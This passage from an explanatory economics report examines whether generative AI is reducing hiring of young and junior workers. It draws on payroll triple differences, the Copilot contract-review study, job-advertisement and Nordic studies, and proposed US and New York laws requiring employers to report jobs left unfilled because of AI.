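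When fewer people quit, though, a firm has fewer posts to refill, so hires fall without any job going missing. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (2026), describe something close to this in France. Since the end of 2022, hires of young people on permanent contracts have fallen more in exposed occupations, but contract terminations have fallen as well, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people can find it harder to get into such firms even when the number of jobs there has not changed.

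Household surveys, by contrast, follow people from one job to the next. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey to measure the share of 22-to-25-year-olds who reported a job each month that they did not have the month before. The share starting work in occupations with no observed AI use stayed at about 2% a month. The share starting in the most exposed quarter of occupations began to lag in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. They found no such fall among workers over 25.

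The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. The measure also includes moves between employers, so some of the fall could come from young people staying in their current jobs. Atkinson and Yamco find that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is lower mainly because fewer people move straight into work from outside the workforce, as many students do when they finish their courses. Layoffs and longer searches by unemployed people contribute little.

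### The triple difference

None of these comparisons removes a slump that hits exposed industries as a whole. Meng and Chen deal with this by subtracting what happened to older workers in the same industries. They first calculate

R = (log young exposed − log young other) − (log older exposed − log older other)

where each term is the logarithm of employment in that group, "exposed" means the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, and "other" means the rest. The young are 22 to 24 and the older workers 35 to 44. The triple difference is the change in R between two dates. It gets its name from subtracting three times: earlier from later, other from exposed, and older from young. For small changes, a difference in logs is close to a percentage change, and unlike percentages, logs add up exactly.

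R does not change if a banking slump cuts employment of young and older workers in exposed industries by the same proportion, but a hiring freeze changes it because of the ageing effect that Iscenko and Curto Millet describe. R can also fall while young people's employment in exposed industries is rising, if that employment grows more slowly than expected from changes in the other three groups.

The table gives the result for the recent period, from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, and for two earlier periods that each cover a recession and its aftermath. The results for all three periods are based on the same 21 states and the same industry ranking.

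| Change in log employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the recent period, employment in exposed industries fell behind by 0.225 among young workers and 0.047 among older workers, a difference of −0.178. Young workers' position in exposed industries therefore fell by about 16% relative to older workers'.

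Meng and Chen then apply the same subtractions to real data on hires and separations, and find the disagreement that the invented table illustrates. When they count all hires and separations, hires contribute −0.046 and separations −0.191, so separations account for about four fifths of the decline. When they use the narrower pair that the Census Bureau recommends, hires contribute −0.148 and separations −0.089, so hires account for more than three fifths. Either way the sum is −0.237, and ageing and differences between the Bureau's employment measures add back 0.059. The two accounts differ by the contribution of very short jobs, which is 0.102 with a margin of error that includes zero.

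Even on the narrower count, departures play a larger role in these figures than in the ADP payrolls. This may be partly because the government records include part-time jobs and firms that have since closed, whereas ADP's main sample contains full-time workers at surviving firms. Older workers in exposed industries may also have become less likely to leave their jobs. In the triple difference, that would show up as extra departures by the young, even though young workers' own separation rate in those industries hardly changed.

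It is also unclear whether employers turned away from young recruits in particular. Young workers change jobs much more often than older ones, so the same percentage cut in hiring reduces their employment by a larger percentage. Suppose firms normally hire 20 young workers a quarter for every 100 they employ, but only 8 older workers per 100. A 10% cut in hiring for both groups then lowers young employment by 2% and older employment by 0.8%. Meng and Chen calculate what young hiring would have been if it had moved in proportion to older hiring, and find that actual young hiring was higher. They measure hiring as a share of employment, though, so a fall in young employment makes young hiring look stronger.

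### What the recessions reveal about AI

The triple difference was −0.168 after the 2001 recession and −0.193 after the recession of 2008–09. Generative AI existed in neither period, so a number close to −0.178 does not by itself show that AI was the cause. Beginners may fare worse in exposed industries when demand weakens. The 2001 recession followed a collapse in technology shares and the 2008–09 recession followed a banking crisis, and technology and finance are among the industries most exposed to AI today.

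This does not rule AI out, because similar totals can have different causes. After both recessions in the table, exposed industries employed fewer older workers as well as fewer young ones. In the recent period, older workers' employment grew clearly in other industries and slightly in exposed ones, though the latter growth is too small to distinguish from zero. This is not the usual pattern in a downturn. Meng and Chen also calculate the triple difference for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoid the recession. Nearly all of the results lie between −0.084 and +0.083, so the recent figure is far outside the normal range.

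Another of their tests is less favourable to an AI explanation. They randomly reassign the "exposed" label among industries 999 times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. This almost never happens when they shuffle labels across the whole economy, but it happens about 12% of the time when they shuffle only within broad sectors. Young workers have fared badly in the sectors where exposed industries cluster, but the data cannot establish that the more exposed industries within a sector did worse because of their exposure.

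The household survey, which classifies people by occupation, gives a smaller and later gap. Its triple difference is −0.018 for November 2022 to June 2025 and −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026. Over the whole period, young employment hardly changed in exposed occupations and grew by about 8% in others, so almost all of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen. But the result is fragile. When Meng and Chen weight every combination of occupation and state equally, so that large ones no longer dominate, it shrinks to −0.020 and could be due to chance.

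### The records that would settle it

Employment totals cannot show which decision an employer made, so Meng and Chen list what the employer's own records would need to include. To identify a hiring freeze, researchers would need the vacancies the firm opened and the offers candidates accepted. For a failure to backfill, they would need to know whether the firm decided to replace each person who left. For dismissals, they would need the reason for each departure, how long the person had worked there, and whether a temporary contract had expired.

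Where seniority rules require firms to lay off their newest staff first, job cuts will fall mostly on young people, and the age pattern will look like a drop in hiring. Meng and Chen find a larger triple difference where union membership is above the median (−0.227) than where it is below (−0.163). That would fit such rules, but they chose this test after seeing their main results and do not treat it as evidence that unions caused the difference.

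The files would also need to record, before each staffing decision, when and how the firm used AI. Otherwise a firm that bought an AI system because it could not afford recruits would look the same as one that bought the system and then stopped recruiting.

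## Measuring what AI adoption does to hiring inside firms

The employer records that Meng and Chen call for would show when each firm started using AI and what staffing decisions it then made. Some researchers have obtained part of this information, the dates when particular firms bought AI or began installing it. These dates let them compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, instead of inferring AI use from an occupation's exposure score.

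### Firms that adopt AI were already different

Comparing adopters with other firms is misleading, because firms choose whether to adopt. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, examine this problem by studying GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type and answers their questions about code. Its business version went on sale in January 2023. Their sample is 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe that already used GitHub to store and manage their code. These companies employ 45 million people, including 38% of US programmers.

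GitHub's licence records show the month in which each company bought Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works for Microsoft's research division. Figures on hires, departures and headcount come from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles. By mid-2025, 62% of the companies had bought Copilot. The table shows how these companies differed from the rest before Copilot existed.

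| Before Copilot went on sale | Later bought Copilot | Did not buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Hires per month, as a share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in headcount, September 2021 to September 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Software engineers, as a share of staff | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Junior workers, as a share of staff | 57.7% | 62.8% |

Some differences between adopters and other firms are harder to see in basic statistics. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that, among firms whose work was exposed to generative AI, those whose 2022 recruitment favoured technical skills, managers and complex roles were more likely to adopt it later. These firms might have changed their hiring after 2022 even without adopting it.

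Raymond and Dillon show how far this can distort the results. After November 2022, technical hiring at firms that would later buy Copilot fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Someone could cite the first figure as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second as evidence that it creates them, but both result from the eventual buyers' heavy recruiting in the 2021 boom. Their hiring had further to fall afterward, and most of the people they had recruited stayed.

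### Contract reviews that predate the product

To isolate the effect of Copilot, researchers need a factor unrelated to hiring plans that led some firms to adopt it earlier than others. Raymond and Dillon found one in GitHub's contracts.

A developer at a large company usually can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers approve it, and getting them together takes effort. But GitHub's customers already had a contract review about once a year, where these people met GitHub's sales staff. GitHub had set the date of each firm's next review before Copilot went on sale, and the researchers use the schedule as it stood in December 2022. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November.

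The researchers compare firms that have had their review with firms still waiting for one in the same month. This works only if hiring in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Firms reviewed early were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, but they were similar in industry, mix of staff and past rates of hiring. Allowing firms of different sizes to follow different trends hardly changes the results.

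The reviews increased Copilot adoption. Before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and that share jumped in the month of the review. A year later, reviewed firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

Hiring began to fall about five months after the review. At twelve months, reviewed firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than they otherwise would have. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, so a 7.6% drop would reduce that to about 51 a quarter.

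Separations did not change measurably. The estimate is a rise of 2.9%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. As the French data showed, fewer hires do not mean fewer jobs if fewer people also leave. Departures did not fall at these firms, so the reduced hiring should eventually mean fewer jobs. The firms also seem to have opened fewer posts rather than struggled to fill them. They advertised about 14% fewer technical vacancies, although this result is only weakly distinguishable from chance, and the time that advertisements stayed up did not change significantly.

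The effect on headcount was too small to detect after one year, so someone looking only at total employment would have missed the drop in hiring. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 of them a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring is 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, about 2% of technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

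### From reviewed firms to adopting firms

The fall from 55 hires to 51 is an average over all reviewed firms, but only some of them bought Copilot because of the review. Others would have bought it anyway, or did not buy it even after the review.

For every 100 firms that have their review, 21.5 have Copilot four quarters later only because of the review. If the review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole fall in the average comes from these firms, so dividing that fall by 0.215 gives the average fall among them. Economists call this a Wald ratio.

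| Quarterly hires, four quarters after review | Change in log hires, all reviewed firms | Rise in share of firms with Copilot | Ratio | Change at firms the review led to adopt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −0.108 | 0.211 | −0.513 | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −0.034 | 0.211 | −0.160 | −15% | −56% to +64% |
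| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +0.050 | 0.238 | +0.212 | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Hires fall by 29% on the quarterly figures, from 55 to 39 a quarter, and by 34% on the monthly figures. Both calculations use logarithms, and for changes this large a difference in logs is no longer close to a percentage. The quarterly ratio is −0.340, which means that hires are multiplied by e^(−0.340), or 0.71. Dividing 7.6% by 20% gives 38%, but this skips the log conversion and mixes two sets of figures, because the 7.6% comes from monthly data and the quarterly equivalent is 7.0%.

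The average firm in the sample hired 39.2 technical workers a quarter in 2024. This is close to the estimate of 39 only by coincidence, because the average covers all the firms and reflects everything that happened to them, while the estimate concerns Copilot alone.

The 29% estimate is so imprecise that its range includes no effect. Even the 7.0% average drop it is based on could be due to chance. The 7.6% monthly figure is statistically significant, so the evidence that reviewed firms hired fewer people is stronger than the evidence on how many fewer hires each adopter made.

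The ratio would also be wrong if reviews affected hiring in some other way, for example because firms hold them when they set their annual budgets. Raymond and Dillon test this by pretending that each review took place a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and find no significant effect. But the test covers only two quarters after the pretend review, and most of the fall in hiring after the real reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower after the pretend reviews and 5% lower after the real ones, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The test therefore can't rule out a slow effect of budgeting.

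A check on accountants is more persuasive. Almost all the firms employ them, and both general AI tools and a freeze on office recruitment could affect how many are hired. Hiring of accountants did not fall after reviews, which suggests that the firms were not cutting recruitment across the board.

### Beginners in coding jobs

Hiring fell most for beginners who would have spent much of their time writing code. To measure how much coding each job involved, the researchers had an AI model read the descriptions of technical jobs that people started between 2018 and 2022. Coding and related work, such as testing and debugging, made up 47% of software engineers' responsibilities but only 7% of systems engineers'.

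Junior hiring fell in all four of the roles with the most coding and rose in all four with the least, though most of the individual estimates are noisy. Hiring of experienced workers did not follow this pattern. In the more code-heavy roles, the estimates imply about seven fewer junior hires per firm each quarter. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits entered these roles, and adoption would reduce that share to 52%.

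The pattern fits better with the way firms divide up programming than with a general slump in technology, which would have hurt beginners in the other roles too. Firms often give beginners small, well-defined pieces of code to write, which a manager can just as easily give to an AI system. Experienced engineers write code too, but they also design systems and check other people's work.

Firms kept recruiting experienced software engineers but became choosier. New recruits to these posts had, on average, 1.3 more years since their first degree, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. A beginner who missed out on a junior post could not easily have taken one of these instead.

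### Which firms the estimate describes

The 29% fall applies to compliers, the firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier and would not otherwise have bought it by then. About half the sample had Copilot by 2024, and the study does not directly estimate the effect on the many firms in this group that would have bought it without a review. Those firms may have hired more because cheaper software led them to start more projects, or they may have bought Copilot early because they expected to replace a lot of work.

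The researchers' estimate of how much of the general slump in technical hiring was due to Copilot depends on which effect they apply and to which firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's hiring fell from 55.3 technical workers a quarter to 39.2, a drop of 16.1. If they apply the average effect of a review to every firm, Copilot accounts for 1.7 of the missing hires, or 10%. If they apply the 29% fall and its equivalents in earlier quarters only to the estimated share of adopters that are compliers, it accounts for 3.1, or 19%. If they assume that all adopters cut hiring as much as compliers did, it accounts for 8.1, or 51%.

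Multiplying the complier estimate by the number of adopters therefore gives 8.1 forgone hires per firm instead of 3.1, and nothing in the data justifies the difference. (Nor do these figures account for applicants whom other firms hired instead.)

Even on the highest estimate, Copilot caused 51% of the hiring slump and the rest had other causes, such as higher interest rates, the correction of pandemic overhiring, changes in the tax treatment of software research and possibly other AI tools. Hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, where the monthly technical hiring rate went from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. But Copilot's share could be higher than 51%, because firms that would have bought it anyway might have cut hiring by more than the compliers did.

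The estimate also covers only the year after reviews held in 2023, when Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. AI agents that carry out whole programming tasks reached large companies later, so the effect on hiring may now be very different. Small and young firms might respond differently from the large companies in this sample, which are 47 years old on average.

### Finding adopters through their job advertisements

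Few researchers have access to a software company's sales records. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identify adopters from job advertisements instead. They searched 199 million US advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", then used an AI model to pick out the jobs that involved bringing generative AI into the firm's own work. A firm that advertised at least one such job counts as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms (3.7%) qualified, and they accounted for 16% of employment.

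Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began falling in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The gap between junior and senior employment also appeared in comparisons within the same firm and quarter.

Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter than the comparison implies, while junior separations fell by 1.1. The paper describes this as an 80% reduction, relative to an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter. But 5.06 appears to be the average for all firms in the sample, and adopters are about five times as large as other firms. They hired 29.9 people a quarter, about half of them junior, so the reduction is closer to 27%.

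Even that could be too high, because the calculation uses numbers of hires instead of logarithms. Suppose every firm cut junior hiring by 20% for reasons unrelated to AI. Adopters would go from about 15 junior hires a quarter to 12, and other firms from about 4 to just over 3. The comparison would then wrongly attribute about two missing hires a quarter at each adopter to AI. The 9% fall in junior employment does not have this problem.

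The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most of the 10,433 firms had advertised a post of this kind. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers expected AI to take over junior work and stopped recruiting in advance, since leaving posts empty is cheaper than dismissing people later. But the early fall could also be due to something else these firms had in common, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

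They have some answers to this objection. The results hold in comparisons within the same industry, and adopters did not shrink more than other firms after unexpected interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021. When they measure from each firm's first advertisement, junior employment is steady for the two years before it, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after two years.

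Their estimate for junior workers as a whole is not directly comparable with the 40% fall for junior software engineers, because it covers employment in every kind of job at firms of many sizes, and a large cut in hiring reduces employment only gradually. In both studies, firms adjusted by hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing them. The contract reviews give stronger evidence that AI was the cause, because GitHub scheduled them in advance, whereas firms choose when to advertise for an AI specialist.

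### Young workers within the same employer

Sweden has records of every employee, but they do not show which employers use AI. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows Brynjolfsson and colleagues in comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employer in the same month.

By the first half of 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The fall was 4.9% for workers aged 26 to 30, while employment of workers over 50 rose by 1.3%.

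The pattern in job advertisements is different. Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could look for a separate fall after each event. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12% relative to others after the rate rise. They fell by another 6% after ChatGPT's release, which could be due to chance. With the 2023 exposure scores that most American studies use, more of the fall comes after ChatGPT's release. The researchers think AI has changed whom employers hire more than how many people they hire.

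The main weakness is that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT, by about as much as the average change afterwards. For the youngest workers, though, the earlier trend went in the opposite direction, and the sharp fall came only in 2024 and 2025. A study of Finland that used the same design found no effect on young people. Nobody has explained the difference, and without records of which employers had adopted AI, it is hard to tell whether Finnish firms used it less or differently.

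### Studies that find no fall

Matthew Baird and three colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub studied the same product as Raymond and Dillon and found the opposite. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* reports that adopting Copilot was associated with a 3% to 5% higher probability of hiring software engineers in a given month, mainly because of entry-level recruits. In Probabl's interview *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, one of the team describes data on tens of thousands of companies over six years.

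The two studies likely disagree in part because firms that bought Copilot were already growing faster. The studies also measure different things. A large company that cuts its hiring from ten engineers a month to eight still has a 100% chance of hiring someone in a given month, while a small company that goes from hiring one engineer a year to one every six months doubles its chance. Raymond and Dillon find that reviews changed the number of people a firm hired but not the chance that it hired anyone. Baird's result could therefore come from smaller firms hiring more often while large ones hired fewer people at a time.

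There is also a good economic reason why some firms might hire more. Raymond and Dillon set out the arithmetic:

workers needed = total tasks × share of tasks given to these workers ÷ tasks each worker completes

Suppose a firm has 1,000 programming tasks a month and gives 40% of them to junior engineers, who complete ten each, so it needs 40 juniors. With Copilot, each junior completes 12.5 tasks, and senior staff take back some of the work, so the juniors' share drops to 35%. If the firm now takes on 1,100 tasks a month, it needs about 31 juniors. If cheaper software leads it to take on 1,500, it needs 42.

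The jobs themselves may also change. Baird's team found that the new recruits had about 5% more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, which analyses US job advertisements, attributes 52% of the fall in the advertisements' AI exposure since late 2023 to employers advertising different jobs and 39% to changes in the tasks within similar jobs. A junior job that survives with different tasks is not a forgone job, although someone who trained for the old tasks may no longer qualify for it.

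The best-known null result comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They asked who used chatbots and which employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after chatbots arrived, they could rule out effects on earnings or recorded hours of more than 2%. They report the same result for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

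In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find that most employers in the exposed occupations have introduced chatbots and that workers report being more productive. Early-career employment has declined in Denmark too, but Meng and Chen cite the study as finding no decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

Part of the difference from the Copilot study probably comes from what the researchers measured. Hours and earnings mostly reflect people who already have jobs, so they barely change when a firm recruits less. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, technical workers are about an eighth of all staff. If adopters had 8% fewer of them after a year, which is roughly what the ratio implies, total employment would be 1% lower. The Danish limit of 2% would not rule out a drop that small. The result for early-career jobs is harder to dismiss, because a hiring cut should show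 up there first.

The Danish comparison could also miss an effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If managers stop recruiting juniors because they expect AI to do the work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, some will stop before their workplace adopts AI. Employment of young people would then fall at both kinds of workplace, and the comparison would show no difference.

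## Asking employers which jobs they did not fill

The comparisons so far infer missing hires from what happened to other firms or workers. But managers know about many of the jobs they left unfilled, so a government could ask them.

### What the Senate bill would count

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (S. 3108) in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It is still in committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's page on the bill. Members of the House introduced their own version in June 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

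Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have 30 days after each quarter to send the Bureau of Labor Statistics four numbers:

- (A) people they laid off, substantially because AI replaced or automated their work
- (B) people they hired, substantially because of AI
- (C) positions that someone occupied at any point during the prior quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill, substantially because AI replaced or automated the work
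- (D) people they are retraining, substantially because of AI

Only clause (C) covers forgone jobs, and it covers only some of them. A firm reports five positions if five employees resign and AI takes over their work, but it reports none if it cancels five posts it had planned to add, because nobody ever held them. *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) presents the bill mainly as a way to count layoffs, so the sponsors may not have had such posts in mind.

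Because of the words "prior quarter", adding up the reports would miss some posts and count others twice, even among posts that workers have left. Suppose someone resigns in February, the firm keeps the post open while it tries an AI system, and in August it decides not to refill the post. The prior quarter is then April to June, when the post was already empty, so it is never counted. If the firm had decided in February, the post would qualify twice on a literal reading, because someone occupied it in both October to December and January to March. The post of a dismissed worker could also be counted twice, under both (A) and (C).

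New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026. The bill, reproduced in *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*, would require businesses to report each year any "positions previously filled" that they have decided not to fill because of AI. It has no "prior quarter" limit, but it still excludes new posts. It covers publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. The first reports would be due in March 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

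The table applies both bills to the 100-person firm, assuming that they cover it and that AI is the only reason for each decision.

| What happened | S. 3108 | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Five employees dismissed | Five layoffs, perhaps also five unfilled posts | Five displaced, perhaps also five unfilled posts |
| Five leavers not replaced, decision at once | Five unfilled posts, perhaps in two reports | Five unfilled posts |
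| Five leavers not replaced, decision six months later | Nothing | Five unfilled posts |
| Five planned posts cancelled | Nothing | Nothing |
| Firm of five never opens | No report | No report |

S. 3108 also requires employers to report their industry, but not the occupation, age or experience of the workers concerned. A post left empty by a retiring manager would therefore look the same as one that a graduate might have filled.

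Congress might not have to rewrite the bill to fix these problems. Clause (E) lets the Secretary of Labor, acting through the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, demand any other information about AI's effects on jobs. Another clause lets the Secretary add the questions to an existing survey instead of creating a new form.

### A question that would catch both

A questionnaire that caught unreplaced leavers and cancelled new posts might read:

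1. In the past three months, how many posts did you decide not to refill after someone resigned, retired or finished a contract? Count them whenever the person left.
2. Three months ago, how many new posts, which nobody had held before, did you plan to open by now? How many of them have you cancelled?
3. How many of the posts in your answers to 1 and 2 would you have filled if AI tools had not been available?
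4. How many of the posts in your answer to 3 would have been open to someone with less than two years' experience?

Question 1 counts each post once, in the quarter when the firm made its decision, and leaves out dismissals, which need a separate question. Question 2 relies on managers' memories of plans they have dropped, which may be inaccurate. It would be better to ask for the plan at the start of the quarter and the outcome at the end.

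Neither version counts jobs that employers never planned. Suppose a manager already uses AI when she draws up next year's budget. Without it she would have asked for ten new staff, but she asks for five and hires all five. Because she cancelled nothing, she can truthfully answer zero to question 2, even though she would have created five more jobs without AI. Both versions also miss jobs at firms that never opened, since there is no employer to ask.

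### Deciding whether AI was the reason

The legal tests also require managers to make a difficult judgement. Suppose five people resign and their manager replaces none of them. AI now does part of the work of all five, but a client has also cut its budget, and the manager would have left two of the posts empty even without AI. New York's bill covers positions left unfilled "in full or in part" because of AI, so she should report five. Her answer to Question 3 above would be three. Under S. 3108, she could defend either number, depending on how she interprets "substantially".

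Law360's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) points out that AI's role may be clear when a chatbot replaces one worker but not when AI tools gradually make a whole team more efficient. If each employer judges that role differently, the total may mean little. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* goes further and calls it "operationally impossible" for businesses to separate AI from restructuring and market shifts. That seems too strong, since managers can often explain their decisions, but it is fair to doubt that they can say exactly how much each factor contributed.

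Employers may also have reasons to give a wrong answer. A company with falling sales might tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that expects trouble from a union or a politician over automation might blame the economy.

### Layoff notices in New York

New York has tried a simple version of the question. In March 2025 the state's labour department added a checkbox to its mass layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology. After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. The number was still zero in Giella's report of December 2026.

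Employers cite AI much more often in public announcements than in their New York filings. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from about 5% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, about eight of the more than 160 companies that filed in New York would have ticked the box, but none did. The comparison is rough, because a few large employers account for many of the announced cuts and may not have filed in New York. Still, the gap suggests that some employers cite AI in public but not on the government form.

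It isn't clear whether companies' announcements or their answers on the form are closer to the truth. Companies may exaggerate AI's role in announcements, or lawyers may advise leaving the box blank when the form does not define what counts. A question about hires that never happened would probably get even less reliable answers, because a layoff leaves a record that an inspector could check.

Other states are following. Connecticut added an AI question to layoff notices in October 2026, and California's version takes effect in July 2027. California's law also requires the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring. That study could produce more useful evidence than the notices.

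### What executives report and expect

Confidential surveys avoid some of these incentives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Over 90% said that AI had not affected their firm's employment in the previous three years. For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, and 8% expected a larger cut. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries.

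That average is a net figure, so the gross loss is larger. The researchers count a small cut as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The firms that expect cuts subtract 0.18 × 2.5 + 0.08 × 7.5 = 1.05% from total employment, and the firms that expect growth add back about 0.35%. A count of forgone jobs would start from the 1.05%. That figure depends on the 7.5%, which is a convention. If large cuts averaged 10%, the gross loss would be 1.25%.

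Some of the British firms that expected a cut also said how they expected it to happen, with around two thirds coming from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving. This is the most direct evidence from employers that AI's effect on jobs will mostly be forgone jobs, but the group was small because only half of one month's respondents were eligible for the question.

The reports of no past effect need not contradict the payroll studies because, as with the Danish data, a cut in junior hiring may barely change a firm's total employment. The executives have accurately forecast their firms' sales and employment, which is a reason to trust their forecasts of how many people they will employ, but not necessarily their estimates of how much of the change is due to AI.

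### Managers choosing between AI and a recruit

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, avoid the problem of past plans by asking about a post that does not yet exist. In mid-2026 they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that their company needed extra long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. About half the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. The others read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

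The average was 3.2 for standardised work, slightly above the midpoint, and about half a point lower for complex work. Managers were randomly assigned a description to read, so the difference must come from the description and not from the kind of firm. It fits the finding from GitHub's customers that hiring fell most among beginners who would have spent their time on routine code.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how many jobs will never be created, because the choice was hypothetical and the managers knew nothing about wages, the cost of the AI system or the quality of applicants. The method could still improve an official survey, because it also let managers answer "We already do this". An employer who gives that answer about a real need for extra staff is reporting a forgone job that clause (C) would miss.

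Before the scenario, the managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% expected to hire more. These are shares of firms, so they don't show how many hires would be affected.

Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall again, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with mixed or stable revenue. Struggling firms may be keener to save money with AI, but some managers may be blaming AI for a cut that weak sales would have caused anyway. A reporting law would have the same problem.

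### Job postings as a substitute

Researchers can observe employers through job advertisements without asking them anything. Advertisements cover new posts as well as replacements, and they change quickly because an employer stops advertising well before its headcount shrinks. After GitHub's contract reviews, for example, companies advertised fewer technical vacancies before any fall in headcount was large enough to detect.

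The evidence on junior jobs is mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies which found that postings for AI-exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but did not fall significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. Another study they cite found that junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones, and that the remaining junior vacancies required more experience. The number of jobs labelled "junior" could therefore hold steady while fewer of them are open to beginners.

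The number of job advertisements can also differ from the number of vacancies. One posting may represent five vacancies or none, and a firm that recruits through personal contacts may not advertise at all. AI makes this mismatch worse by making advertisements easier to write. When a posting took a manager an hour to write, the effort discouraged employers who were not serious about hiring. Emma Wiles and John Horton studied the use of AI to draft job posts on an online labour market and found that it led employers to post more jobs they had little intention of filling.

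Suppose employers used to advertise 100 jobs and fill 80. With AI they advertise 120 and fill 70. Postings have risen 20% and hires have fallen 12.5%, so a researcher who relied on postings would conclude that demand for workers was growing. Postings are more useful as an early warning than as a count of jobs, and should be checked against hires a few months later.

### Combining reports with payroll records

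Employers' answers and payroll estimates have different weaknesses. Payroll comparisons include jobs that managers never planned, but also losses that AI did not cause. Managers can explain their decisions, but only the ones they remember and are willing to report. S. 3108 already tells the Bureau of Labor Statistics to analyse the reports every other quarter together with any other relevant data. A sensible procedure would be:

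1. Put the four questions, and one about dismissals, to a random sample of employers whose wage records the government already holds. Ask when each firm began to use AI, and include firms that don't use it.
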